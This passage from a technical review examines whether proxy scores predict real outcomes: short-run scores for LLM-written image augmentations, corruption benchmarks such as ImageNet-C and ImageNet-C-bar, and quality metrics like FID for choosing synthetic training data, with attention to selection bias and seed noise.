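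On SVHN, where the one-epoch score does predict the outcome, fine-tuning improved the 20-epoch results of both models. On CIFAR-10 it helped Qwen and slightly hurt OlympicCoder. Because both models improved on SVHN and got worse on CIFAR-100, the score is a more likely cause than a peculiarity of one model. Part of the drop on CIFAR-100 could come from a lack of variety, since the ten top scorers from a fine-tuned model may resemble each other, and the best of ten similar candidates tends to be worse than the best of ten varied ones. But the average over the retrained candidates didn't improve for either model, and a lack of variety doesn't explain that as easily.

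Shrestha and colleagues conclude more broadly that it is better to take the best of a few generated candidates than the best of thousands, because a large search selects the candidates that the score most overrates. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this, since brute-force search had the highest average one-epoch score of the five sources and the lowest average accuracy after 20 epochs. But the brute-force transformations also came from a different generator, which could only combine up to three standard operations, while the language models could write any code. If a score is only noisy, choosing from more candidates of the same kind doesn't make the choice worse. They describe but don't run a simple experiment to check this, which would train for 20 epochs with each of ten transformations drawn at random from the 6,000 and test whether they do better than the ten with the highest scores.

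### How far the twenty-epoch results can be trusted

Every accuracy in the study comes from a single run. This matters little for the largest differences, such as the 7.6 points between fine-tuned Qwen and brute-force search on CIFAR-10. But on SVHN, the best language-model transformation reached 95.9% and AutoAugment reached 94.8%, and Shrestha and colleagues say they can't separate that difference from variation between runs.

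The fixed policies were also at a disadvantage. Each got one run, and nobody tuned RandAugment's two settings, whereas each search's score is the best of up to ten runs, judged on the test images. If chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten equally good transformations will appear about 0.8 points better than it is. Brute-force search beat TrivialAugment by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, so its 6,000 trials may not have improved on TrivialAugment, which needs no trials. Correcting for chance in the same way would barely change the CIFAR-10 margin between the language models and TrivialAugment, which is 8.4 points for fine-tuned Qwen.

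### The case for searching

Choosing an augmentation to suit the data can matter a great deal. Cutout, which helped on CIFAR-10, raised the error of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 from 13.2% to 32.5% when Cubuk and colleagues trained it on 1,000 house-number images. The policy that AutoAugment found for the same images lowered the error to 8.2%. It often inverted colours, which makes sense for house numbers, but good policies for CIFAR-10 almost never did this. Müller and Hutter report that TrivialAugment needs tuning for object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them.

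Search methods have also improved since then. In *FreeAugment*, Bekor, Nayman and Zelnik-Manor (2024) learn the number, type, order and strength of the transformations together. They use gradients, which indicate how a small change in the policy would change the validation error, so they don't need a separate trial for each policy. They report results at least as good as those of earlier searches, both on photographs and on sketches, paintings and clip art, where defaults designed for photographs are less likely to fit.

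Xiao, Yu and Yu (2025) collected published results for Wide-ResNet-28-10 in *Sample-aware RandAugment*. On CIFAR-10, six of the twelve search-based methods in their table beat TrivialAugment, by up to 0.4 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, only one does, by 0.2 points. FreeAugment is 0.2 points ahead of TrivialAugment on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 behind on CIFAR-100. Most of these numbers come from each method's own paper, with somewhat different training, so differences this small are weak evidence either way.

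Xiao and colleagues' own method needs no search either. It measures how confidently the network already classifies an image, and distorts easy images more than hard ones. It reached 84.64% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.33% for TrivialAugment. That was the highest of the results they show for six values of the setting that controls this adjustment. The lowest, 84.44%, is still slightly above TrivialAugment's score but well within that score's margin of error.

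Methods that adjust the augmentation while the final network trains seem the most promising answer to the problem of reduced trials, because they don't rely on a short run to predict a long one. Ctrl-A works this way with close to the same compute as TrivialAugment, and Christensen and colleagues report competitive accuracy on four image benchmarks.

In *ActiveAugment*, Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) choose augmentations according to the network's current weaknesses. For every image, their program makes one altered copy with each available transformation and keeps the copy that combines high uncertainty in the network's prediction with a large change in the network's internal representation of the image. They compared this method with AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment on eight datasets, four of them medical, using between 10 and 800 labelled images. ActiveAugment did best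 overall, most clearly when labels were scarce.

ActiveAugment's gains may not all come from selection, because it also trains on the unaltered images and adds a second training objective that pulls images of the same class together. The rival methods did neither. The clean test sets contained only 100 images each, so at 90% accuracy a single score has a standard error of 3 points. ActiveAugment had little or no advantage over the other augmentation methods on clean photographs, but it was consistently among the best on the medical images. Its gains were clearest on a larger test set that included copies altered by the transformations used in training. The gains were smaller when Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi left one transformation out of training and tested on it.

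## Do augmentations that score well on a corruption benchmark help with other corruptions?

A researcher may want a network that copes with any kind of image damage, but a corruption benchmark includes only some kinds. An augmentation may raise the benchmark score without helping much with the others.

### What ImageNet-C is meant to measure

The best-known benchmark of this type is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It contains ImageNet's validation photographs damaged by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. Three add noise, four blur the picture, four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight, and four are digital (altered contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of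 ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but only 38.1% of the corrupted ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built their benchmark to test networks on corruptions they weren't trained on, so they discourage training on its 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so. They allow training with other distortions, as well as ordinary cropping and mirroring. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation. The 15 are meant to represent image corruption in general, which they do only if a network that does well on them would also do well on other corruptions.

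### Shifted copies that look like motion blur

The rules forbid particular transformations, but a different transformation can produce nearly the same image. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one simple type of transformation, by overlaying randomly transformed copies of every image. None of the networks trained on motion blur, yet those trained with geometric transformations, such as sideways shifts, did much better on motion-blurred test images than a network trained on clean images. Colour transformations brought no gain. Overlaying several copies of a photograph, each shifted by a few pixels, smears the edges much as a moving camera does.

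Modas and colleagues found a similar effect for noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, blending images with randomly recoloured copies of themselves and adding no noise. Accuracy on the noise corruptions rose from 27.3% to 67.4%, because the blended images often look grainy.

This makes it hard to remove the overlap between an augmentation policy and the benchmark by deleting the operations they share. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) dropped contrast and colour changes from AutoAugment training before testing on ImageNet-C, but acknowledged that some of the remaining operations could still be correlated with the corruptions.

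### The minimal sample distance

Mintun and colleagues then measured how closely an augmentation resembles a corruption. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only default augmentation and used its last hidden layer to turn each image $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to these numbers over a fixed sample of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

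Two transformations count as similar if their values of $f$ are close together, even if they alter the pixels in quite different ways.

An augmentation policy produces many different transformations, so the researchers had to decide which of them to compare with the corruption. The average transformation turned out to be a poor choice. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy. The average of the mixture, meanwhile, moved steadily away from impulse noise. Networks can apparently learn a corruption from rare examples, so Mintun and colleagues used the closest single transformation instead. If $A$ is a set of transformations drawn from policy $p_a$, and $p_c$ is the distribution of a corruption, the minimal sample distance is

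$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c) = \min_{a\in A}\Big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\Big\rVert$$

To test whether this distance predicts error, they took nine simple transformations, five geometric and four of colour, and used every subset as an augmentation policy, for a total of $2^9 = 512$. They trained a network with each policy and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Features from a different network gave a similar pattern, with slightly lower correlations.

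Part of the correlation could come from variety, since a policy with more transformations has more chances to produce one close to any given corruption. But variety can't explain all of it, because the effect also depended on which transformation was added. Adding solarization, which puts bright pixels into an image, brought policies much closer to impulse noise and hardly changed their distance to motion blur, while sideways shifts mainly brought them closer to motion blur.

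Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, a policy that overlays randomly transformed copies of an image, and trained networks on small subsets of them. Networks trained on the transformations most similar to the corruptions were about one point more accurate than networks trained with ordinary AugMix, and those trained on the least similar were about five points less accurate. So a policy needs some transformations that resemble the corruption, but making most of them similar adds little.

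### Ten corruptions unlike the first fifteen

If augmentations score well because they resemble the benchmark's corruptions, they should lose much of their advantage on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to check this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, at ten severities each. From these they drew 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions with five severities each. They considered only candidates on which the average error of a network with default augmentation was within 1% of its average error on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, the search for corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C would probably have picked the harshest ones.

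The distance between a candidate benchmark $\mathbb{C}'$ and the original $\mathbb{C}$ is

$$d(\mathbb{C}',\mathbb{C}) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'}\Big[\min_{c\in\mathbb{C}}\lVert \bar f(c') - \bar f(c)\rVert\Big]$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over random versions of a corruption. The researchers kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance, among them checkerboards, concentric waves and sparkles. They fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed on the result.

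The table gives average errors for a ResNet-50, in percent. The last column divides each method's improvement over the baseline on the new corruptions by its improvement on the old ones.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only (baseline) | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted in the style of artworks) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
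| Patch Gaussian (noise in a random square) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| ANT (noise learned by an adversary) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment (distortion by a disturbed image-processing network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix together | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every method lost at least a third of its gain on the new corruptions, and Patch Gaussian lost almost all of it. Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C, but AutoAugment is ahead by 0.9 points on the new corruptions. Both figures are averages of five runs whose standard deviation was at most 0.4 points, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the reversal. The ranking also reversed on CIFAR-10, where Patch Gaussian's error rose from 17.0% to 23.8% and AutoAugment's from 19.4% to 21.0%.

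The choice of corruptions is a bigger source of doubt. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without two of the ten, checkerboards and a pattern called blue noise, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, against 57.4% for the baseline. AutoAugment would lose its lead on ImageNet, and both methods would barely improve on the baseline. The loss of Patch Gaussian's large advantage is therefore a firmer result than AutoAugment's small lead. AugMix would still be about three points better than the baseline.

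An inflated score doesn't always lead to a wrong choice here either. DeepAugment with AugMix is the best of all these methods on both ImageNet-C and the new corruptions, though its gain falls from 17.1 points on the first to 9.4 on the second. It lowers error by 31 points on noise of a single frequency but by only about two points on inverse sparkles. A researcher who used ImageNet-C to choose between just Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would pick the one that does worse on the new corruptions.

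### Networks that are robust for other reasons

The baseline's error hardly changed, but the new corruptions might still be harder for robust networks in particular. As a control, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation.

| Model | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt trained with weak supervision | 38.1 | 39.2 |
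| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| The same network trained by the Noisy Student method | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Two of the control models got slightly worse and three got better, whereas all seven augmentation methods got worse. The control is imperfect because Noisy Student includes some augmentation, but it makes it unlikely that the augmentation methods got worse because the other corruptions are harder in general.

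Similarity to the benchmark's corruptions doesn't explain all of the losses. Stylized-ImageNet lost two thirds of its gain on the new set, even though a photograph repainted as an artwork resembles none of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that Stylized-ImageNet mainly helps against fine-grained disturbances, which are less common in the new set.

### A benchmark can mislead without being tuned on

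The drop in these gains doesn't mean that researchers tuned the augmentations on ImageNet-C. Lopes and colleagues tried to avoid overfitting the benchmark by choosing Patch Gaussian's settings based on how well networks handled six strengths of Gaussian noise, provided that accuracy on clean images stayed above a minimum. But Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and two others are also types of noise.

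Lopes and colleagues' results show that Patch Gaussian helped much more with noise than with other corruptions. On a version of ImageNet-C with 12 of the corruptions and no extra JPEG compression, it lowered a ResNet-50's average error by 13% relative to the baseline. The reduction was only 3% on the nine corruptions other than noise, which implies a reduction of about 42% on the three kinds of noise. With the larger ResNet-200, error on those nine fell by 7%, so there was a small benefit on corruptions other than noise.

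This fits the causal form of Goodhart's law, since the added noise raises the score directly, and it can happen even if nobody chooses settings by the benchmark. Selection may also happen across a whole field, since researchers are more likely to adopt a method that does well on the standard test. AutoAugment, whose search rewarded accuracy on ordinary images, kept the largest share of its gain. With seven methods, this is only suggestive, and AutoAugment's wide mix of operations could explain this result equally well.

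Mintun and colleagues favour breadth as the explanation. A policy with many different transformations is more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption, and the broader methods did tend to hold up better. The researchers also point out that learning to handle motion blur by training on shifted copies is real generalization, though within a family of similar transformations.

PRIME uses a still broader mix of random filters, warps and colour changes. Modas and colleagues set their strengths by looking at the images, aiming for the strongest distortion that left the content recognizable. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME reached 55.0% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for AugMix. To investigate the difference, they made 100 augmented versions of each of 1,000 photographs and measured the distance from each corrupted version of a photograph to its nearest augmented version.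 In the features of a separately trained network, the average distance was 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME. This supports the link between similarity and score with a different measure, but it can't show whether PRIME covers corruptions in general or just happens to be close to the 15 in ImageNet-C.

### From artificial damage to real photographs

A researcher who wants a classifier for real photographs may not care about sparkles and checkerboards. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) therefore collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes. They compared errors on these photographs with errors on ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs.

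| Training of a ResNet-50 | Error on artificial blurs | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

Across the ten models in the full comparison, error rates on artificial and real blur have a rank correlation of about 0.94, so artificial blur is a good guide to which models handle real blur better. It is less useful for estimating the size of the benefit, since the best method gained 20 points on artificial blur and seven on real blur. With only 1,000 photographs, each error rate on real blur has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank AugMix and DeepAugment reliably.

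The gains also carried over to ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error there from 63.9% to 53.2%, while error on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that artificial benchmarks are a sound way to measure robustness. But in the same study, a network trained on North American shopfronts had an error of 56.7% on French ones, about twice its usual rate. AugMix lowered this only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. For photographs of clothing that differed in size, viewpoint or how much of the item was hidden, no method helped much beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy.

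*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that robustness to artificial changes at most weakly predicted robustness to changes that occur naturally in image data. Training on more diverse data was the only method that helped with several natural changes.

Mintun and colleagues suggest both results could be right. If gains carry over only between similar changes, the answer depends on how closely each study's artificial corruptions resemble its real images. The results for real blur fit this explanation well because artificial blur resembles it. The results for French shopfronts also fit, since no noise or blur filter imitates foreign architecture. ImageNet-R fits less easily, because an embroidered dog looks nothing like a blurred one, although both change the texture that networks rely on. Mintun and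 colleagues did not test the idea on real photographs. One could do so by measuring how far each augmentation lies from each set of real images and checking whether that distance predicts the gain.

### Holding out whole kinds of corruption

Mintun and colleagues propose treating robustness as a second learning problem on top of classification, with augmentations as the training examples and corruptions as the test examples. This dataset is tiny, with 15 corruptions to test on and often about ten basic transformations to learn from. A researcher should therefore choose an augmentation using one group of corruptions and report its performance on a dissimilar group. Both groups can use the same photographs, because only the corruptions need to be new.

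They say the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the 15 to serve this purpose. Speckle noise, for example, closely resembles Gaussian noise. A developer of Patch Gaussian could instead tune it on blur and weather and report results on noise, or the other way round. The group used for reported results should also contain many kinds of corruption, since removing two of ten was enough to erase AutoAugment's lead.

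Some recent studies test augmentations on both the original corruptions and dissimilar ones. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) does this for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and also tests adversarial attacks and changes of image style. Every method that kept some training images close to the originals beat plain training in overall robustness. But DeepAugment did poorly on CIFAR and very well on ImageNet, so a ranking of augmentations on one dataset may not hold on another.

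Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, also use both sets of corruptions, and they exclude every noise type in the test sets from the noise augmentation they use for comparison. Their headline result, 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, is from the original benchmark. They also use the original 15 corruptions for comparisons with the public leaderboard RobustBench, so researchers still have a strong incentive to do well on those.

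The evidence so far supports using ImageNet-C to find augmentations that help with other corruptions, but not to estimate how much they help or to rank augmentations with similar scores. AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half their gains on corruptions chosen to be dissimilar to the benchmark's, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) overstates Mintun and colleagues' result when it describes it as a finding that augmentations work well only because they resemble the benchmark.

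Li and colleagues point out that huge collections of web images already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so models trained on them have been exposed to most of ImageNet-C's corruptions even if nobody added them on purpose. Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Across 58 models, scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on the new distortions varied widely.

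Li and colleagues also fine-tuned one large vision transformer on about 336,000 images with the same six distortions, to check that the distorted images were still recognizable. Its average accuracy on them rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. They don't recommend this as a way to make models robust, and they suspect that the fine-tuned model relies on cues people wouldn't use. Without such training, the best models already matched or beat the best human observers on most of the distortions. Li and colleagues see this as real progress on unexpected distortions, but the models differ in size, design and training data as well as augmentation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much augmentation contributed.

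## Do quality scores identify the synthetic data that helps most?

A corruption benchmark at least scores a trained network, but people who use generative models often choose their synthetic data before they train a network, using a quality score computed from the images or texts themselves. They do this because training on every option takes a lot of time and computation. A generator can produce hundreds of thousands of images, there may be several generators with several settings each, and for some tasks a person has to label the images before training. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, 2026) describes the usual practice as saving the generator at several points in its training, keeping the version whose images have the best quality score, and taking all the synthetic images from that version.

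### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual quality score for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A program passes the real and the generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 numbers per image from one of its last layers. It then summarizes each set of images by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For real images $x$ and generated images $y$,

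$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_x-\mu_y\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_x+\Sigma_y-2(\Sigma_x\Sigma_y)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

With only one number per image, the FID formula would reduce to $(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2+(\sigma_x-\sigma_y)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with the right mean but half the spread has an FID of 0.25, and so does one with the right spread but a mean that is off by 0.5. The first produces plausible images that are too alike, while the second produces varied images that are all slightly wrong. These flaws might harm a classifier very differently, even though the FID is the same.

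FID also ignores labels. If a generator produces perfect images of cats and dogs but swaps their labels, its FID is excellent, and a classifier trained on those images learns to confuse the two. An exact copy of the training set has an FID of zero but adds no new information. FID's features come from Inception-v3, which was trained on everyday photographs, so they may miss what matters in a picture of a skin lesion.

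### Training on generated images alone

*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) is the best-known early demonstration that a better FID doesn't always mean more useful training data. Ravuri and Vinyals replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images and tested it on real photographs. They called its accuracy the classification accuracy score.

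One of their generators was BigGAN-deep, which is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. Lowering its truncation setting gives better-looking images with less variety. Another was VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into codes and learns to generate new codes. Ravuri and Vinyals also used VQ-VAE-2 to make near-identical reconstructions of the real training images by compressing and restoring them. The table shows some of their results, in order of FID.

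| Training images | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.5 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions of real images | 8.7 | 69.9% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 28.7 | 41.0% |
| VQ-VAE-2, new images | 38.1 | 54.8% |

Anyone choosing by FID would have preferred BigGAN-deep to VQ-VAE-2 and lost at least 12 points of accuracy. They would even have preferred BigGAN-deep's images to ones that are hard to tell from real images. A single FID score also does not show failures in individual classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's best images misclassified every real photograph of a balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula.

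Across BigGAN-deep's truncation settings, FID predicted accuracy better than Ravuri and Vinyals suggest. They report a correlation of only 0.16 between the two, but the figures in their table give about −0.9 without the setting of 2.0. The setting with the lowest FID was also within 3.6 points of the best accuracy. But FID was badly misleading for comparing different kinds of generators.

Ravuri and Vinyals then added the generated images to the real ones instead of replacing them, which is how most people want to use synthetic data. This mostly made the classifier worse. The only improvement, about 0.2 points in top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the classifier's top five predictions), came from BigGAN-deep at some of its lowest truncation settings, which had produced images that were nearly useless alone. VQ-VAE-2, which had scored best in the first comparison, did worse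 than BigGAN-deep here. A plausible reason is that the real images already provide variety, so the added ones mainly need to be correct. Image generators have improved enormously since 2019, so the accuracies are out of date. But the experiment showed that the classification accuracy score is a poor proxy for the value of added data, even though it comes from training a real classifier.

### Copies, and realistic mistakes

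Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, keep the two uses apart with two measures. Quality is the performance of a classifier trained only on generated data, divided by that of one trained only on real data. Utility compares the gain from adding generated data with the gain from adding the same amount of new real data:

$$U = \frac{a_{rg}-a_r}{a_{rr}-a_r}$$

Here $a_r$ is the classifier's score with the original real data, $a_{rg}$ is the score after adding generated data, and $a_{rr}$ is the score after adding more real data. They limit the result to between 0 and 1.

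In an artificial two-class problem, they replaced a growing share of the generated data with copies of training examples. Utility fell steadily, while a measure of how well real and generated examples mix rose. They also compared two simple ways of making new points from data arranged in two spirals. One method, SMOTE, places a point on the line between two neighbours. The other shifts a point by the difference between two of its neighbours, which can take it outside the area already covered. Classifiers trained only on points from either method did as well as those trained on real data, but average utility was 0.41 for SMOTE and 0.73 for the other method.

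Simionescu and Costa found similar disagreements among image generators. On CIFAR-10, the generator that ranked third on FID had a utility of zero, and the one that ranked fourth had the highest utility. The tests used a collection of random decision trees as the classifier, which few people would use on photographs. Simionescu and Costa warn that utility depends on the classifier, so these rankings may not hold for a modern image network.

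Realistic images can also reproduce faults in the originals. In *The Beauty or the Beast*, Xing, Nan and colleagues (2023) used chest X-rays of children. Most of the healthy patients' X-rays had a letter R in about the same place. StyleGAN2 (a generator of the same family as BigGAN) reproduced the letter, but a diffusion model did not reproduce it properly. The diffusion model also had a worse FID, 25.7 against 9.9 for StyleGAN2, and two experts identified 80% of its images as fake.

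Xing and colleagues pretrained a network on each set of generated images and fitted only its last layer to real X-rays. With StyleGAN2 images, the network was 1.8 points more accurate than one trained on real X-rays, but after the researchers cropped out the letter, it was 13.3 points less accurate. With diffusion images, it was less than a point behind both before and after cropping. StyleGAN2, the more realistic generator, had therefore looked useful largely because it copied the letter, a clue that has nothing to do with pneumonia. Checking downstream performance would not have revealed this either, since the real test images had the same letter.

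*Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) gives weaker evidence against FID. Adding synthetic images to a set of real aerial or satellite images worsened FID from 2.1 to 21.3, while the average performance of six networks rose slightly, from 76.5 to 77.6. But the 2.1 comes from comparing real images with real images, and almost any synthetic addition would raise it, so the result is little evidence about whether FID can choose between two generators. People in the same study also rated one dataset as more realistic than another, by 3.42 to 3.09 out of 5, although networks performed worse with it, scoring 58.3 rather than 66.2.

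Siedel and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images that they repainted in the style of artworks. The share with the lowest FID gave neither the highest accuracy nor the highest robustness. When they trained only on synthetic versions of Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was highest with 80% of the images repainted, and robustness was highest with all of them.

### Six generators, seven amounts, three datasets

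Most of these examples compare only a few generators, so their results could disagree with a metric by chance. Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, ran a larger comparison for object detection, where a network draws a box around each object. They used three datasets: pedestrians in crowded streets, potted plants in varied scenes, and traffic signs. For each dataset, they generated 3,000 images with each of six generators. A detector proposed the boxes for these images, and a person corrected them. They then added synthetic images in seven amounts, from 10% to 150% of the number of real ones, and trained a YOLOv11 detector on each of the 42 combinations of generator and amount. They ran the training twice, once from scratch and once starting from a detector already trained on a large general dataset.

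They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which scores how well a detector finds the objects, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how closely the boxes must fit. It is given here on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared mAP with many quality metrics, including FID, similar distances computed with a newer network called DINOv2, and differences in the number and size of the boxes.

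The amount of synthetic data complicates this comparison. Suppose that more synthetic images raise mAP whichever generator they come from, and that a metric also tends to improve as the pool of images grows. The metric and mAP will then be correlated over the 42 results even if the metric can't tell a good generator from a bad one. Someone who can afford 1,000 synthetic images wants to know which generator to get them from, and that correlation is no help. Marian and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to each quantity against the amount $a$,

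$$\text{mAP} = \alpha + \beta a + \varepsilon, \qquad M = \gamma + \delta a + \eta$$

and correlated what was left over, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$. They also computed every distance on samples of the same size, since such distances depend on the number of images.

Few correlations remained significant after this correction and a further one for the number of metrics tested. When the detector was trained from scratch, a small number did, and which metrics these involved depended on the dataset. For potted plants, two measures of distance between the real and generated images in Inception features had rank correlations of −0.47 and −0.45 with mAP, so generated images closer to the real ones tended to help more. For traffic signs, distances of this kind correlated more weakly with mAP, and some correlations had the opposite sign. With the pretrained detector, only one correlation remained significant,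 at −0.52 for traffic signs, and its metric was meant to detect overfitting to the training images.

Even these are less reliable than 42 results would suggest, because the results come from only six generators. The rankings are unstable when each amount of synthetic data is considered separately. With the pretrained detector and potted plants, one metric's rank correlation with mAP was −0.77 at 25% synthetic data, +0.77 at 50% and −0.09 at 100%. With six generators, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant, and none of these three does.

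### The cost of choosing by metric

A weak correlation matters little if the generators perform about equally well, so Marian and colleagues also measured the regret from choosing a generator by metric. Regret is the mAP of the best generator at a given amount minus the mAP of the generator ranked first by the metric. The table gives the average regret over amounts of 25%, 50% and 100%. For comparison, it also gives the largest gain over real data alone among the 42 combinations.

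| Training | Dataset | Times the metric found the best generator | Average regret | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Pedestrians | 0 of 3 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| From scratch | Potted plants | 3 of 3 | 0.00 | 4.9 |
| From scratch | Traffic signs | 1 of 3 | 0.79 | 1.4 |
| Pretrained | Pedestrians | 1 of 3 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Pretrained | Potted plants | 1 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Pretrained | Traffic signs | 1 of 3 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

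With training from scratch, the regret is small compared with the gain for pedestrians and potted plants, but at least half of the gain for traffic signs. It is also at least half of the gain in the first two pretrained rows.

But this table shows the metrics at their best, because each row uses whichever metric had the lowest regret, from a shortlist that Marian and colleagues drew up using correlations in the same data. The six rows use five different metrics, none of them standard FID, and a researcher who has to pick a metric before training can't know which of the five to trust. The three perfect results for potted plants also amount to only one correct choice out of six if one generator is best at all three amounts and the metric barely changes with the amount. Marian and colleagues, who call the exercise exploratory, don't give the regret from choosing a generator at random, which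 would show how much the metrics contributed.

### The best of 42 results

The same study is an example of the selection problem in direct comparisons. Its headline gains are relative increases in mAP of 7.6% for pedestrians and 30.6% for potted plants, both for models trained from scratch. Each is the best of 42 combinations, and Marian and colleagues picked it by its score on the test set. They used the validation set only to decide which epoch of each training run to keep.

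They had trained every combination once, with seed 0, and then repeated three of the winning comparisons with seeds 0, 1 and 2.

| Winning combination | Gain in the original run | Average gain over three seeds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, pretrained | 0.86 | 0.00 | −2.74 to 2.74 |
| Potted plants, pretrained | 0.61 | −0.80 | −4.54 to 2.94 |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.08 to 1.53 |

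Both small gains with the pretrained detector disappeared when the results were averaged over three seeds. These averages are, if anything, too high, because they still include the seed that made the combinations look good. If seed 0 gave the same result when rerun, the two new seeds averaged −0.4 points for pedestrians and −1.5 for potted plants. The winning pedestrian combination had a standard deviation of 0.85 points between seeds. With that much noise, the best of 42 equally good combinations would on average appear almost two points better than it is, which is well above the 0.86-point gain.

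The gain for traffic signs held, although it was not much larger to begin with. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.07 points, so luck could have changed the result very little. Marian and colleagues didn't repeat the two headline results, gains of 3.5 and 4.9 points. These are probably too large to be luck alone, and mAP also rose on average across the generators as the team added more images, but the exact figures are likely to be somewhat high.

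### Language models as judges of text

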